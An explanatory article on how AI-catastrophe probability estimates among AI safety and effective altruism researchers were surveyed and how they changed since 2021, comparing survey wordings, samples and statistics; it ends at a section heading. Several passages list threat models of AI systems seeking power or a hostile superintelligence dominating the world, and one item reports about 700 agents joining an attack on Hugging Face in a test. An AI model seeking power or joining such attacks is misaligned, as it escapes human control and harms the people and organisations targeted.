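# How AI catastrophe estimates within the AI safety and effective altruism communities have changed since 2021

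## Who is being asked, and what the questions mean

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk, informally called P(doom), is a person's judgement of how likely artificial intelligence is to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. It is usually given as a percentage, but it can't be calculated from past cases because there are none. Since about 2021, researchers, conference organisers and forum users have repeatedly collected these estimates from people who work on AI risk or take a serious interest in it. Language models improved enormously over that period, but it is hard to establish whether the estimates rose too, because the surveys reached different people and asked about different events.

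### The concerned community

"Concerned community" is shorthand for several groups, most of whose members already thought the risk was serious before anyone surveyed them. Safety researchers study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in universities, and at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Governance researchers work on laws, standards and international agreements for AI. Existential-risk organisations study AI alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and some of their staff work mainly on subjects other than AI. Examples are Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

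Two larger and looser groups surround these professionals. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes effective altruism as a movement of people who try to help others as much as they can with the resources they have. Its supporters have grown more concerned over time that AI could end humanity, and critics complain that this draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, started in 2009 by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many of its readers have no professional connection to AI.

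The groups overlap heavily. A single MIRI researcher might answer a staff survey, a conference questionnaire, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum and the LessWrong census, and so be counted four times. Agreement between surveys is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Many people also joined these circles because they already thought the risk was large, which partly explains the high averages.

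### What counts as a catastrophe

Extinction is the narrowest outcome used in these estimates. In the strict biological sense set out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. Civilisation could collapse without extinction, because people live scattered across the planet and some depend little on modern infrastructure. An AI-driven process that wrecked global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. Someone could therefore consistently put the chance of collapse at 20 percent and the chance of extinction at 2 percent.

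Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not people survive. Survey writers often combine it with extinction. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016, uses the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says she and her colleagues wanted to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people live on. She acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's probability is for literal extinction. She thinks the share may be low because some respondents named other disasters in their written comments. Headlines that report the combined figure as "the risk of extinction" are therefore wrong, possibly by a lot.

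"Existential catastrophe" is broader still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, uses the term for cases where intelligent life that began on Earth dies out prematurely or its prospects for a good future are drastically and permanently damaged. Read strictly, his definition doesn't settle whether it would be an existential catastrophe if humans died out but machines with lives worth living survived. Other survey writers instead ask whether the future will be "drastically" worse than it could have been. Readers of a 2021 survey that used this wording disagreed about whether losing a tenth of the future's value was enough or whether nearly all of it had to be lost. Forum users have since polled one another on what counts as doom.

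The table sorts five scenarios by the three commonest wordings.

| Scenario | Extinction | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Future drastically worse than it could have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes, on most people's values |
| Some people survive, with no say over what AI systems do | No | Yes | Yes |
| People live in comfort, but AI systems permanently make every important decision | No | Probably | Depends on how the respondent values such a life |
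| People stay in charge and achieve a small part of what they could have | No | No | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and then recovers | No | No | Probably not |

A respondent with fixed beliefs should usually give a higher number for wordings further to the right. If one survey used the first wording and a later one used the third, estimates would probably rise even if respondents had learned nothing new about AI.

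### Cause, date and condition

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom circulated an informal questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Oxford that asked separately about AI risk and risk from all causes. The median answer was 19 percent for human extinction before 2100 from any cause, and 5 percent for extinction through superintelligent AI. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5 percent. For the worst engineered pandemic, the medians were 10 percent for a billion deaths and 2 percent for extinction. Participants apparently thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone, which is one reason surveys of this community tend to treat AI catastrophe and the end of humanity as nearly the same thing.

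Even "caused by AI" has a narrow and a wide reading. Some researchers count only cases in which AI systems escape human control. Others count any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI, including one in which a terrorist uses a model to design a virus.

Michael Aird, a researcher on existential risk, began a public database in 2020 to gather the estimates that individuals and groups had published. By 2021 he had about fifteen AI estimates to compare, but he warned that most were not directly comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten, from his book *The Precipice*, covers the next hundred years. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and covers only one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power against human wishes. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, gave a number only for AI systems that optimise adversarially against humans. The database also has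 no sampling frame (a list of people who could have been asked). Because it holds only the estimates that people happened to publish, it is a poor basis for an average, though it is a good record of what they had said.

Time limits are easy to lose when estimates are repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported this correctly in the body, but the summary at the top gave the period as "this decade", which had only three or four years left. The risk over a limited period can never exceed the risk over all time, and it may be much lower for someone who expects advanced AI late in the century.

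Some estimates are also conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two estimates that appeared around the same time as Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thinks a slowdown is likely, his overall estimate could still be well below Irving's.

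The condition that matters most for trends is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI,

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100).

Someone might think AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Their unconditional estimate of catastrophe is then 12 percent. If they see a run of impressive models and decide AGI is 90 percent likely by 2100, that estimate rises to 18 percent, even though they think AGI is as dangerous as before.

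AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they give this a 50% chance moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in answers collected in December 2024, according to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). If opinion in the AI safety and effective altruism communities moved in the same direction, that alone should have raised their estimates of risk by a fixed date somewhat, so flat estimates would need explaining as much as rising ones.

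### Medians, means and spread

Most reports summarize all the answers with one number, and the choice of number matters because a few answers are much higher than the rest. Suppose five people answer 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The median, the middle answer when they are sorted, is 10 percent. The mean, or average, is 27 percent, which is higher than four of the five answers. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, is 10 to 20 percent by the usual method.

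If the most worried person comes down from 90 to 50, the mean falls to 19 and the median stays at 10. If instead all five keep their original answers and a sixth person joins who also answers 90, the median rises to 15 and the mean to 37.5, though nobody has changed their mind. Any survey that reaches new people each year risks this composition effect.

The median can also stay the same while disagreement grows. If the five people, who roughly agreed, had instead answered 1, 2, 10, 60 and 90, the median would still be 10, but the interquartile range would stretch from 2 to 60.

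### Machine-learning researchers as a benchmark

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of people who publish at leading machine-learning venues, the median probability given for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who received the general version of the question, so the answers were skewed much like the invented ones above.

Grace and her colleagues had randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of that question, so the survey also tests the effect of wording. One group estimated the risk from future AI advances in general, a second the risk from human inability to control AI systems, and a third the risk from AI advances within the next hundred years. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first, but the median was 10 percent for the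 second and 5 percent for the first. The hundred-year version also had a median of 5 percent, even though the first version had no time limit. Respondents evidently do not work through the logic of these questions as carefully as the people who write them, so small differences between surveys with different wordings deserve little weight.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a newer edition of the survey published in September 2026, presents answers from December 2024. The median for the general question doubled to 10 percent, as Portfolio reports, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. The mean is probably the better guide to how much opinion moved, because people answer in round numbers and a small shift in the share giving each answer can move the median from 5 to 10. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a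 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the new edition, 51 percent did so across the three versions of the question combined. The response rate also fell from 15 to 10 percent, and the survey team suspects that the survey reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

Most of these respondents are not members of the concerned community. AI Impacts puts a rough upper limit of 10.3 percent on that community's share in 2023, based on the respondents who said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject had a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else.

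Different audiences can give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University, where people who had chosen to attend an event on AI existential risk answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before it began. Their median answer fell in the 40–60 percent band. The Harvard survey added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered bands instead of a blank space, and took place more than two years later, so the difference in audience may not explain the whole gap. But those changes alone seem unlikely to explain the difference between 5 percent and about 50 percent.

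### Model milestones

AI Impacts collected its 2022 answers in the summer before ChatGPT was released, its 2023 answers in the autumn after GPT-4 was released, and its latest answers just before the release of the 2025 agents. These agents are programs built on language models that take actions on a computer as well as producing text.

- **June 2020:** OpenAI opens access to GPT-3, which writes fluent text from a short prompt.
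- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and language models reach a mass public.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **January and February 2025:** OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Anthropic releases Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.
- **2026:** Companies and consumers hand agents work such as market research and contract negotiation, as the Los Angeles Times reports. In July about 700 OpenAI agents join an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, according to the investigation summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

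## Surveys sent to named researchers and staff

People who send a survey to a known group can count how many didn't answer, which isn't possible with an open poll. Two such surveys went to AI safety and governance researchers, in August 2020 and May 2021. Both took place between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and many of the recipients worked at the same organisations. But the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 10 percent in 2020 and, on the closest matching question, 30 percent in 2021. If a change of method can triple the median in nine months, a rise of the same size between two later surveys may have nothing to do with progress in language models.

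### The survey of August 2020

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 people to learn which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers found most plausible. They received 75 replies (56 percent) and published a short version of the results as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). The recipients worked at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the Montreal machine-learning institute Mila and half a dozen other organisations, and some worked independently. Clarke and his colleagues tried to limit the survey to people who had taken the time to form their own view of the risk.

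The survey team used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, and counted one as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covers AI systems that kill everyone, a war that would not have happened without AI, and a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. A reader pointed out that it would also cover a nuclear war that ruined the world in 2050, if a well-behaved AGI built before then would have prevented it. The team replied that they had meant to include such cases but hadn't made this clear, and guessed that few respondents had thought of them.

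The published summary leaves out the overall estimate, but one of the team gave it in a forum comment in June 2021. With no time limit, the mean was 23 percent and the median 10 percent. For the next 50 years, the mean was 12 percent and the median 5 percent. Individual answers ran from 0.1 to 100 percent, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, who described the unpublished full paper in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The respondents were estimating something broader than extinction, and they were counting war and misuse as well as AI systems that go wrong by themselves. Alexander therefore misread the results when he concluded that people in the field mostly put about 10 percent on human extinction through unaligned AI. Their probability for that outcome was presumably lower.

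Clarke and his colleagues also asked respondents to imagine that people aligned with effective altruism, the rationality movement around LessWrong, or longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority) did no further work on AI safety and governance. Under that assumption, the median estimate rose from 10 percent to 25 percent, and the mean from 23 percent to 32 percent. The respondents evidently thought their own community was preventing a large part of the risk (more than half going by the medians, a little over a quarter going by the means), though they were not neutral judges of this. An ordinary estimate from this group therefore already accounts for the safety work its members expect, so it can fall because that work is going well, even if they think the technology is as dangerous as before.

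In the main part of the survey, respondents assumed that an AI-related existential catastrophe had happened and divided their probability among five explanations and a catch-all:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The team labelled this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book.
- Several AI systems, which their developers have accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
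- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Humans fight a war that developments in AI have made possible or worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

The medians for the five scenarios were almost equal, between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for the catch-all was 20 percent. They don't add up to 100 because each median was taken separately. Hardly any respondents spread their own estimates this evenly. 64 percent of them gave a probability of 10 percent or less to at least three of the scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Answers lay an average of 13 points from the mean for the hostile superintelligence, and between 9 and 18 points across all six options. Clarke and his colleagues calculated that this distance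 would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Alexander noticed a slight tendency for people to worry most about risks from their own field, with policy researchers more concerned about war and misuse and technical researchers more concerned about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

Trends in these estimates are hard to interpret because two people who both answered 10 percent may have had different catastrophes in mind. If one was thinking of a rogue AI system and the other of a war between great powers, an impressive new language model might raise the first estimate and leave the second unchanged.

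The survey's only direct evidence about changes of mind is that 69 percent of respondents had lowered their probability for the hostile superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and his colleagues warn that these respondents may just have come to expect some other catastrophe sooner, rather than become less concerned. A person can also lower their probability for one scenario while raising their total probability of catastrophe.

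Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die). Clarke later wrote that he would have asked fewer questions requiring exact probabilities, because many of the concepts were too vague for them. Respondents may have interpreted the same question differently without the team noticing, in which case the averages combined answers to different questions.

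### The survey of May 2021

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, ran the survey published as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) to check a prediction he had made in 2017. He had predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put more than a 10 percent chance on researchers failing to solve some technical safety problem and the future permanently losing much of its value as a result. He decided to test this after quoting it on the EA Forum, where he was criticising an analysis that gave a low probability to one class of AI scenarios.

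Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy to forward the survey to everyone there who worked on long-term AI topics. About 117 people received it between 3 and 26 May, and 44 (38 percent) replied. The number of recipients is uncertain. At OpenAI the survey went into a chat channel with 85 members, with a request to reply only if they fitted the description, and Bensinger's contact guessed how many members fitted it. The Future of Humanity Institute's representative thought that between five and eight of the people he had included perhaps shouldn't count.

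Bensinger asked two questions about the chance that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been". One was about this happening because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research, and the other was about it happening because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended, which researchers call misalignment.

The safety-research question is hard to answer without some idea of how much research would be "enough." In a note, Bensinger suggested comparing our world with one in which ten thousand top researchers, running as emulated human brains, spend the equivalent of 200 years on technical safety well before anyone builds AGI. Someone who thinks that even this effort would often fail should give a low answer to the safety-research question and a high one to the misalignment question. One respondent answered 20 percent to the first and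 90 percent to the second because they considered technical research necessary but nowhere near sufficient. Another, who answered 26 and 66 percent, thought that the builders of AGI might apply a solution badly or not at all, that safe systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or that the problem might have no solution. A few respondents gave a slightly higher answer to the safety-research question than to the misalignment question. One of them answered 73 and 70 percent because some AI dangers other than misalignment also have technical solutions.

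The mean answer to the safety-research question was about 30 percent, and the median was 20 percent. For the misalignment question, the mean was about 40 percent and the median was 30 percent. Answers ranged from 2 percent on both questions, given by a respondent who thought humanity had about a 94 percent chance of achieving AGI, to 98 and 96 percent.

Respondents also added many caveats, some of which involve larger differences than the one between the two surveys. One person gave 50 percent for misalignment but thought the answer should be more like 15 percent on the most plausible narrow reading. This respondent argued that the question, taken literally, might also cover futures in which nobody ever develops AI good enough to get humanity close to the best outcome, and that this isn't misalignment in any useful sense. The same person's answer could therefore have moved by 35 points without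 any change in their beliefs about AI. Another respondent couldn't tell whether to count a wonderful future that might have been far better still, and gave 20 percent as a compromise between the two readings.

The answers also depended heavily on where people worked. Of the 44 respondents, 27 named an employer, and five of those were at MIRI. These are the answers to the misalignment question:

| Employer | Mean | Median |
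|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 40% | 30% |

The gap was wider on the safety-research question, where the mean was 70 percent at MIRI and about 19 percent among people who named another employer. These groups are tiny, and Bensinger's results can't show whether MIRI made its staff pessimistic or hired people who already were. But an average for "safety researchers" clearly depends on how many of them work at MIRI. Bensinger checked whether his colleagues at MIRI were unusually likely to reply and found little sign of it, since they made up about 15 percent of the recipients and 19 percent of the respondents who named an employer.

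Bensinger had expected at least 80 percent of the technical safety and strategy researchers who named one of the five organisations to put more than 10 percent on the safety-research question, but only 11 of 19 (58 percent) did. Among technical researchers only, it was 10 of 15. Bensinger thought that the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also took the result as some evidence that he had been wrong from the start. At least two of the 19 had answered exactly 10 percent, so counting answers of 10 percent or more would have raised the total from 11 to at least 13.

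Before publishing the results, Bensinger invited forum readers to guess them in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021). The three readers who gave figures all guessed too low. Michael Aird, who kept the database of published estimates, expected a mean of 14 percent and a median of 6 percent on the safety-research question. He assumed that about a quarter of the respondents would be from MIRI and would average 40 percent, and that everyone else would average 7 percent. He overestimated MIRI's share, but his guess was still far too low because both groups were much more worried than he thought. A second reader guessed a mean of 18 percent and a median of 10 percent. That reader's own answer was 20 percent, the same as the true median, but they had thought they were more worried than the typical researcher. A third guessed an average of around 20 percent for both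 questions.

Comments in the thread suggest that the question's wording affected answers. Bensinger's note about the ten thousand researchers led Aird to change his own answer from 2.5 to 4 percent, and another reader wrote that it had completely changed how they understood the question. Survey respondents often skip explanatory notes, as one of Clarke's team remarked about their own survey, so some of the 44 may have answered without reading this one.

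### Why the two surveys disagree

Aird had predicted the results incorrectly, and they surprised him. Bensinger's numbers were roughly the fourth highest of about fifteen estimates in Aird's database, though many of the earlier estimates had come from people at the same organisations. Aird would have expected a survey of 44 such people to produce numbers near the middle of the list. He was most puzzled by the contrast with Clarke's survey, because the two projects were so alike.

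| | August 2020 | May 2021, misalignment question |
|---|---|---|
| Invited, replied | 135, 75 | About 117, 44 |
| Organisations in both | MIRI, Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI, Open Philanthropy | The same four |
| Organisations in one only | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Mila, AI Impacts and five others | OpenAI (with recent leavers), DeepMind |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | Future worth drastically less than it could have been |
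| Causes | Anything that different choices about AI would have prevented | AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted |
| How people answered | Chose from 33 percentages | Wrote a number |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |

The causes should have pushed the numbers in the opposite direction. Clarke's respondents were counting war and misuse, which Bensinger's misalignment question mostly leaves out, so the 2020 estimates should have been higher. The real gap is therefore wider than it looks. The median respondent in 2020 gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI systems a combined 50 percent of the probability, given a catastrophe. Half of 10 percent is 5 percent, which makes the difference from Bensinger's 30 percent sixfold instead of threefold. (This is only a rough correction. The catch-all probably included some misalignment too, and the median person on one question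 needn't be the median person on another.)

Part of the gap between the means in Bensinger's and Clarke's surveys comes from who answered. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in Clarke's survey worked at MIRI, about 2 percent, compared with 19 percent in Bensinger's. Leaving out the five known MIRI staff lowers Bensinger's mean for misalignment from 40 to about 35 percent. Also leaving out the 17 people who gave no employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, lowers it to 28 percent, five points above Clarke's 23. The comparison is not quite fair, because Clarke's 23 percent includes people who gave no employer, but it suggests that about half of Bensinger's respondents account for a good part of the gap.

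The medians don't converge in the same way. Among people who named an employer other than MIRI, the median for misalignment was still 26 percent, compared with 10 percent in Clarke's survey. The gap isn't due to AI company staff either, because the OpenAI respondents gave lower answers on average than Bensinger's respondents as a whole. Bensinger said his guess was that Clarke's list contained more people who had once thought carefully about AI risk but worked mainly on something else, such as biosecurity.

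The answer format may matter more. Clarke's respondents chose from a list that began at 0.0001 percent and had fourteen options below 10 percent but only two above 90. Bensinger objected that such a list makes low answers look normal. He had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65 percent, though he doubted that the order of the options mattered much. Clarke's reason for using the list was that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to write them down themselves. Both points could be right. Such a list would probably lower the answers of people who were unsure but not those of confident pessimists, which would lower the median much more than the mean. The results have that pattern, but so would a survey that reached more people with low estimates, and nobody tested the two formats on the same group.

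The surveys also worded the outcome differently, although both phrases were supposed to mean the same thing. The member of Clarke's team who joined the discussion thought that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe". They also thought that some of their own respondents might have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition. Bensinger thought that losing a tenth of the future's potential was enough to count. His respondents never saw this threshold, but anyone who shared it had good reason to give a higher number.

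Bensinger also suggested that numbers in the forum debate that led to the survey may have anchored some respondents who had followed it, meaning that they started from those numbers and adjusted too little. Respondents also knew that the person asking worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some may have wanted to agree with him or avoid looking complacent. Aird found it hard to believe that these effects could be so large, but he had no better explanation and ended up suspecting a combination of small effects and chance.

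Social pressure can also push estimates down. One respondent to the August 2020 survey remembered feeling uneasy about giving 65 percent to things for which they expected well-regarded effective altruists to say 10, and worrying that they would make themselves or the community look weird. They gave their real numbers anyway, but they had noticed their estimates drifting downwards in conversation with people whom high numbers might put off. Bensinger thought this happened a lot in public, because people who call a risk large sound like cranks, whereas calling it small but worth attention sounds sober and scientific.

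If reluctance to look alarmist were the main explanation, anonymous surveys should have produced higher numbers than named, public estimates. Aird replied that they mostly hadn't. The 2008 Oxford conference questionnaire, AI Impacts' first survey of machine-learning researchers and Clarke's survey were all anonymous, and all three gave lower averages than Bensinger's. The uneasy respondent answered that only Clarke's was a fair comparison, since one of the others was very old and another had polled a different kind of researcher. That is reasonable, but Clarke's is also the hardest of the three to dismiss. Reluctance to look alarmist may well have lowered many public estimates, but it doesn't explain why one anonymous survey gave a much higher average than another.

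Chance can't explain the whole gap, at least in the means. Suppose the answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of 27 points, which is plausible for answers that run from nearly 0 to nearly 100 and bunch towards the low end. The typical size of a chance difference between the two means is then

√(27²/44 + 27²/75) ≈ 5 points.

The actual difference was 17 points on misalignment, more than three times that, and 7 points on the safety-research question, which chance could easily produce. The calculation assumes respondents were drawn at random from one population, but each chose whether to reply.

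The survey results could differ in this way even if nobody changed their mind between August and May. MIRI's larger share probably raised Bensinger's mean, and wording, answer format and a more AI-focused list of recipients probably explain most of the remaining difference. It is impossible to say how much the anchoring mattered. The difference in response rates, 56 versus 38 percent, may also have mattered, depending on how nonrespondents would have answered.

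People kept citing Bensinger's figures for years. When they came up in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), a commenter objected that a survey of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI obviously selects for people who take the risk seriously. In fact, no respondent named DeepMind as their employer, though some who left the field blank may have worked there.

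### Later surveys of researchers and staff

Bensinger called his survey a one-off. The later ones reached different groups, and not all of them produced a usable number.

The most useful later survey would probably be *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders in and around effective altruism. In October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, its researchers wrote to 229 people who they believed knew a lot about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 (47 percent) replied. The survey was mainly about which policies and projects deserved funding, but it also covered respondents' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. The public announcement doesn't include the answers. Rethink Priorities put the results in a shared folder, at first open only on request and later to anyone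 with the link, and asked readers to follow a policy on what they may pass on. The survey has therefore played little part in the open discussion of trends, although it was larger than either Clarke's or Bensinger's.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, surveyed its staff in April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4. *Conjecture internal survey* (2023) reports 23 responses but not the number of staff, so the response rate is unknown. The questions used AI Impacts' phrase about extinction or severe disempowerment. For a catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the median estimate was 70 percent and the mean 59 percent. For one caused by AI in any way, including deliberate misuse, the median was 80 percent and the mean 71 percent. Several respondents complained that the questions had no time limit, and the author suspected that most people were thinking of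 roughly this century. The estimates accounted for safety work by Conjecture and others, so they would presumably have been higher without it.

The means are lower than the medians, the reverse of the pattern in the 2020 and 2021 surveys, because the outliers at Conjecture were low. Unlike AI Impacts' respondents in 2023, Conjecture's staff gave the narrower question the lower estimate, as logic requires. Each employee saw both versions and could keep the answers consistent.

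The wording was so close to AI Impacts' that it can hardly explain why the median was 80 percent at Conjecture and 5 percent among machine-learning researchers. A commenter on the Conjecture results gave the obvious reason, which is that people who agreed with the company's founder, Connor Leahy, were more likely to join. Leahy reportedly put the chance of doom at around 90 percent and had started Conjecture to work on alignment in a world where AGI was close. The commenter argued that the survey would have come out much the same whether or not the danger was real, and that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. This seems right. The survey is good evidence of what Conjecture's employees believed, and it was useful of them to say so publicly, but it shouldn't change anyone's view of the risk much.

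The medians also suggest a misleading trend. They rise from 10 percent in 2020 to 30 percent in 2021 and 70 or 80 percent in 2023, a period that includes the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But MIRI's five respondents had already given a median of 70 percent for misalignment in 2021, and Conjecture's staff gave the same median for loss of control two years and several model generations later. The match is partly luck, because the samples were small and the questions were worded differently. Still, there is no rise between these two organisations, both of which are known for their pessimism.

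AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, ran two surveys in 2024, one for alignment researchers and one for effective altruists who don't do technical alignment work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports about 125 responses from the researchers and 250 from the effective altruists, but no probability of catastrophe for either group. Respondents instead rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. AE Studio had no list of recipients and found nearly all respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the surveys were more like an open poll than like Clarke's. It donated 40 dollars for each respondent who qualified. The alignment researchers were still a professional group, because they had to hold a current grant to qualify. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 percent said they led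 or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

The researchers generally didn't believe that current work was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and more than 60 percent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. These answers give some idea of the mood, but they can't be converted into estimates of risk. Someone could hold both views whether they put the risk at 5 percent or 90 percent, since even a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is a strong reason to slow down.

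AE Studio also asked respondents to predict how their own community would answer. Bensinger's forum readers had underestimated how worried researchers were in 2021, but in 2024 the alignment researchers overestimated one another's worry. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did, and they were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. The effective altruists overestimated their community's interest in AI. On a five-point scale of how promising a cause was to work on, they gave AI risk an average of 3.84 but predicted 4.43. Funding may be one reason, because Open Philanthropy and other large funders gave AI and other existential risks a higher priority than most of these respondents did.

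Members of this community are therefore unreliable guides to what the rest of it thinks, so their impressions can't substitute for repeating the surveys, which nobody has done. More recent estimates from people in similar jobs come from events, such as a 2026 summit whose attendees gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

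## Estimates collected at meetings and conferences

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs effective altruism conferences, also holds a much smaller, invitation-only meeting called the Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026, shortly before that year's summit, the organisers surveyed attendees about existential risk, the arrival of AGI and how the field should divide its resources. They described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. Their published summary covers the 59 people who agreed to have their answers included. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the summary, and the organisers checked it by hand.

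### What the summit's attendees answered

The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34.1 percent. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reported medians of 20 and 30 percent in 2021, but the similar figures don't show that opinion stayed the same over the next five years, because the questions differed. The 2021 questions had no deadline and covered more outcomes, which should have raised the estimates, but they were only about AI, which should have lowered them.

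The summit question doesn't mention AI, so an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would count if it killed everyone. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and mostly had in mind the after-effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. The median of 25 percent is therefore an upper limit for AI. The figure for AI alone may not be much lower, because it is hard to see how a pandemic could leave people alive but permanently powerless. But at the Oxford conference in 2008, the median for extinction from all causes was almost four times the median for AI, and the 2026 ratio is unknown.

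The most common answers were between 20 and 29 percent, with a second cluster at 50 percent and above. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine people (15 percent) answered 70 percent or more, which is the main reason the mean is so far above the median. All 59 answers add up to about 2,012 points. The nine highest must account for between 655 and 855 of those points, so the other 50 people averaged between about 23 and 27 percent.

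Nobody answered less than 5 percent, whereas the lowest answer to Clarke's 2020 survey was 0.1 percent. Sceptics may have become rarer in the field, but CEA is also unlikely to invite many people with estimates that low to a meeting about preventing AI catastrophe.

The standard deviation of the answers was 24.2 points. If the 59 people were a random sample from a much larger group, the standard error of the mean (the typical size of a chance error) would be

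24.2/√59 ≈ 3 points,

and the group's true mean would probably lie between 28 and 40 percent. But the sample was not random. CEA chose whom to invite, some of those people came, some of the attendees answered, and some of those let CEA publish their answers. The organisers acknowledged that the last step added a bias of its own. They didn't say how many people attended or replied, so nobody outside can calculate a response rate.

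The missing answers could change the mean by far more than 3 points. If 160 people attended, about the number CEA planned for in 2023, 101 answers are missing. The mean for the whole summit would be 25 percent if those 101 people would have averaged 20 percent, and 44 percent if they would have averaged 50 percent.

### What respondents meant by disempowerment

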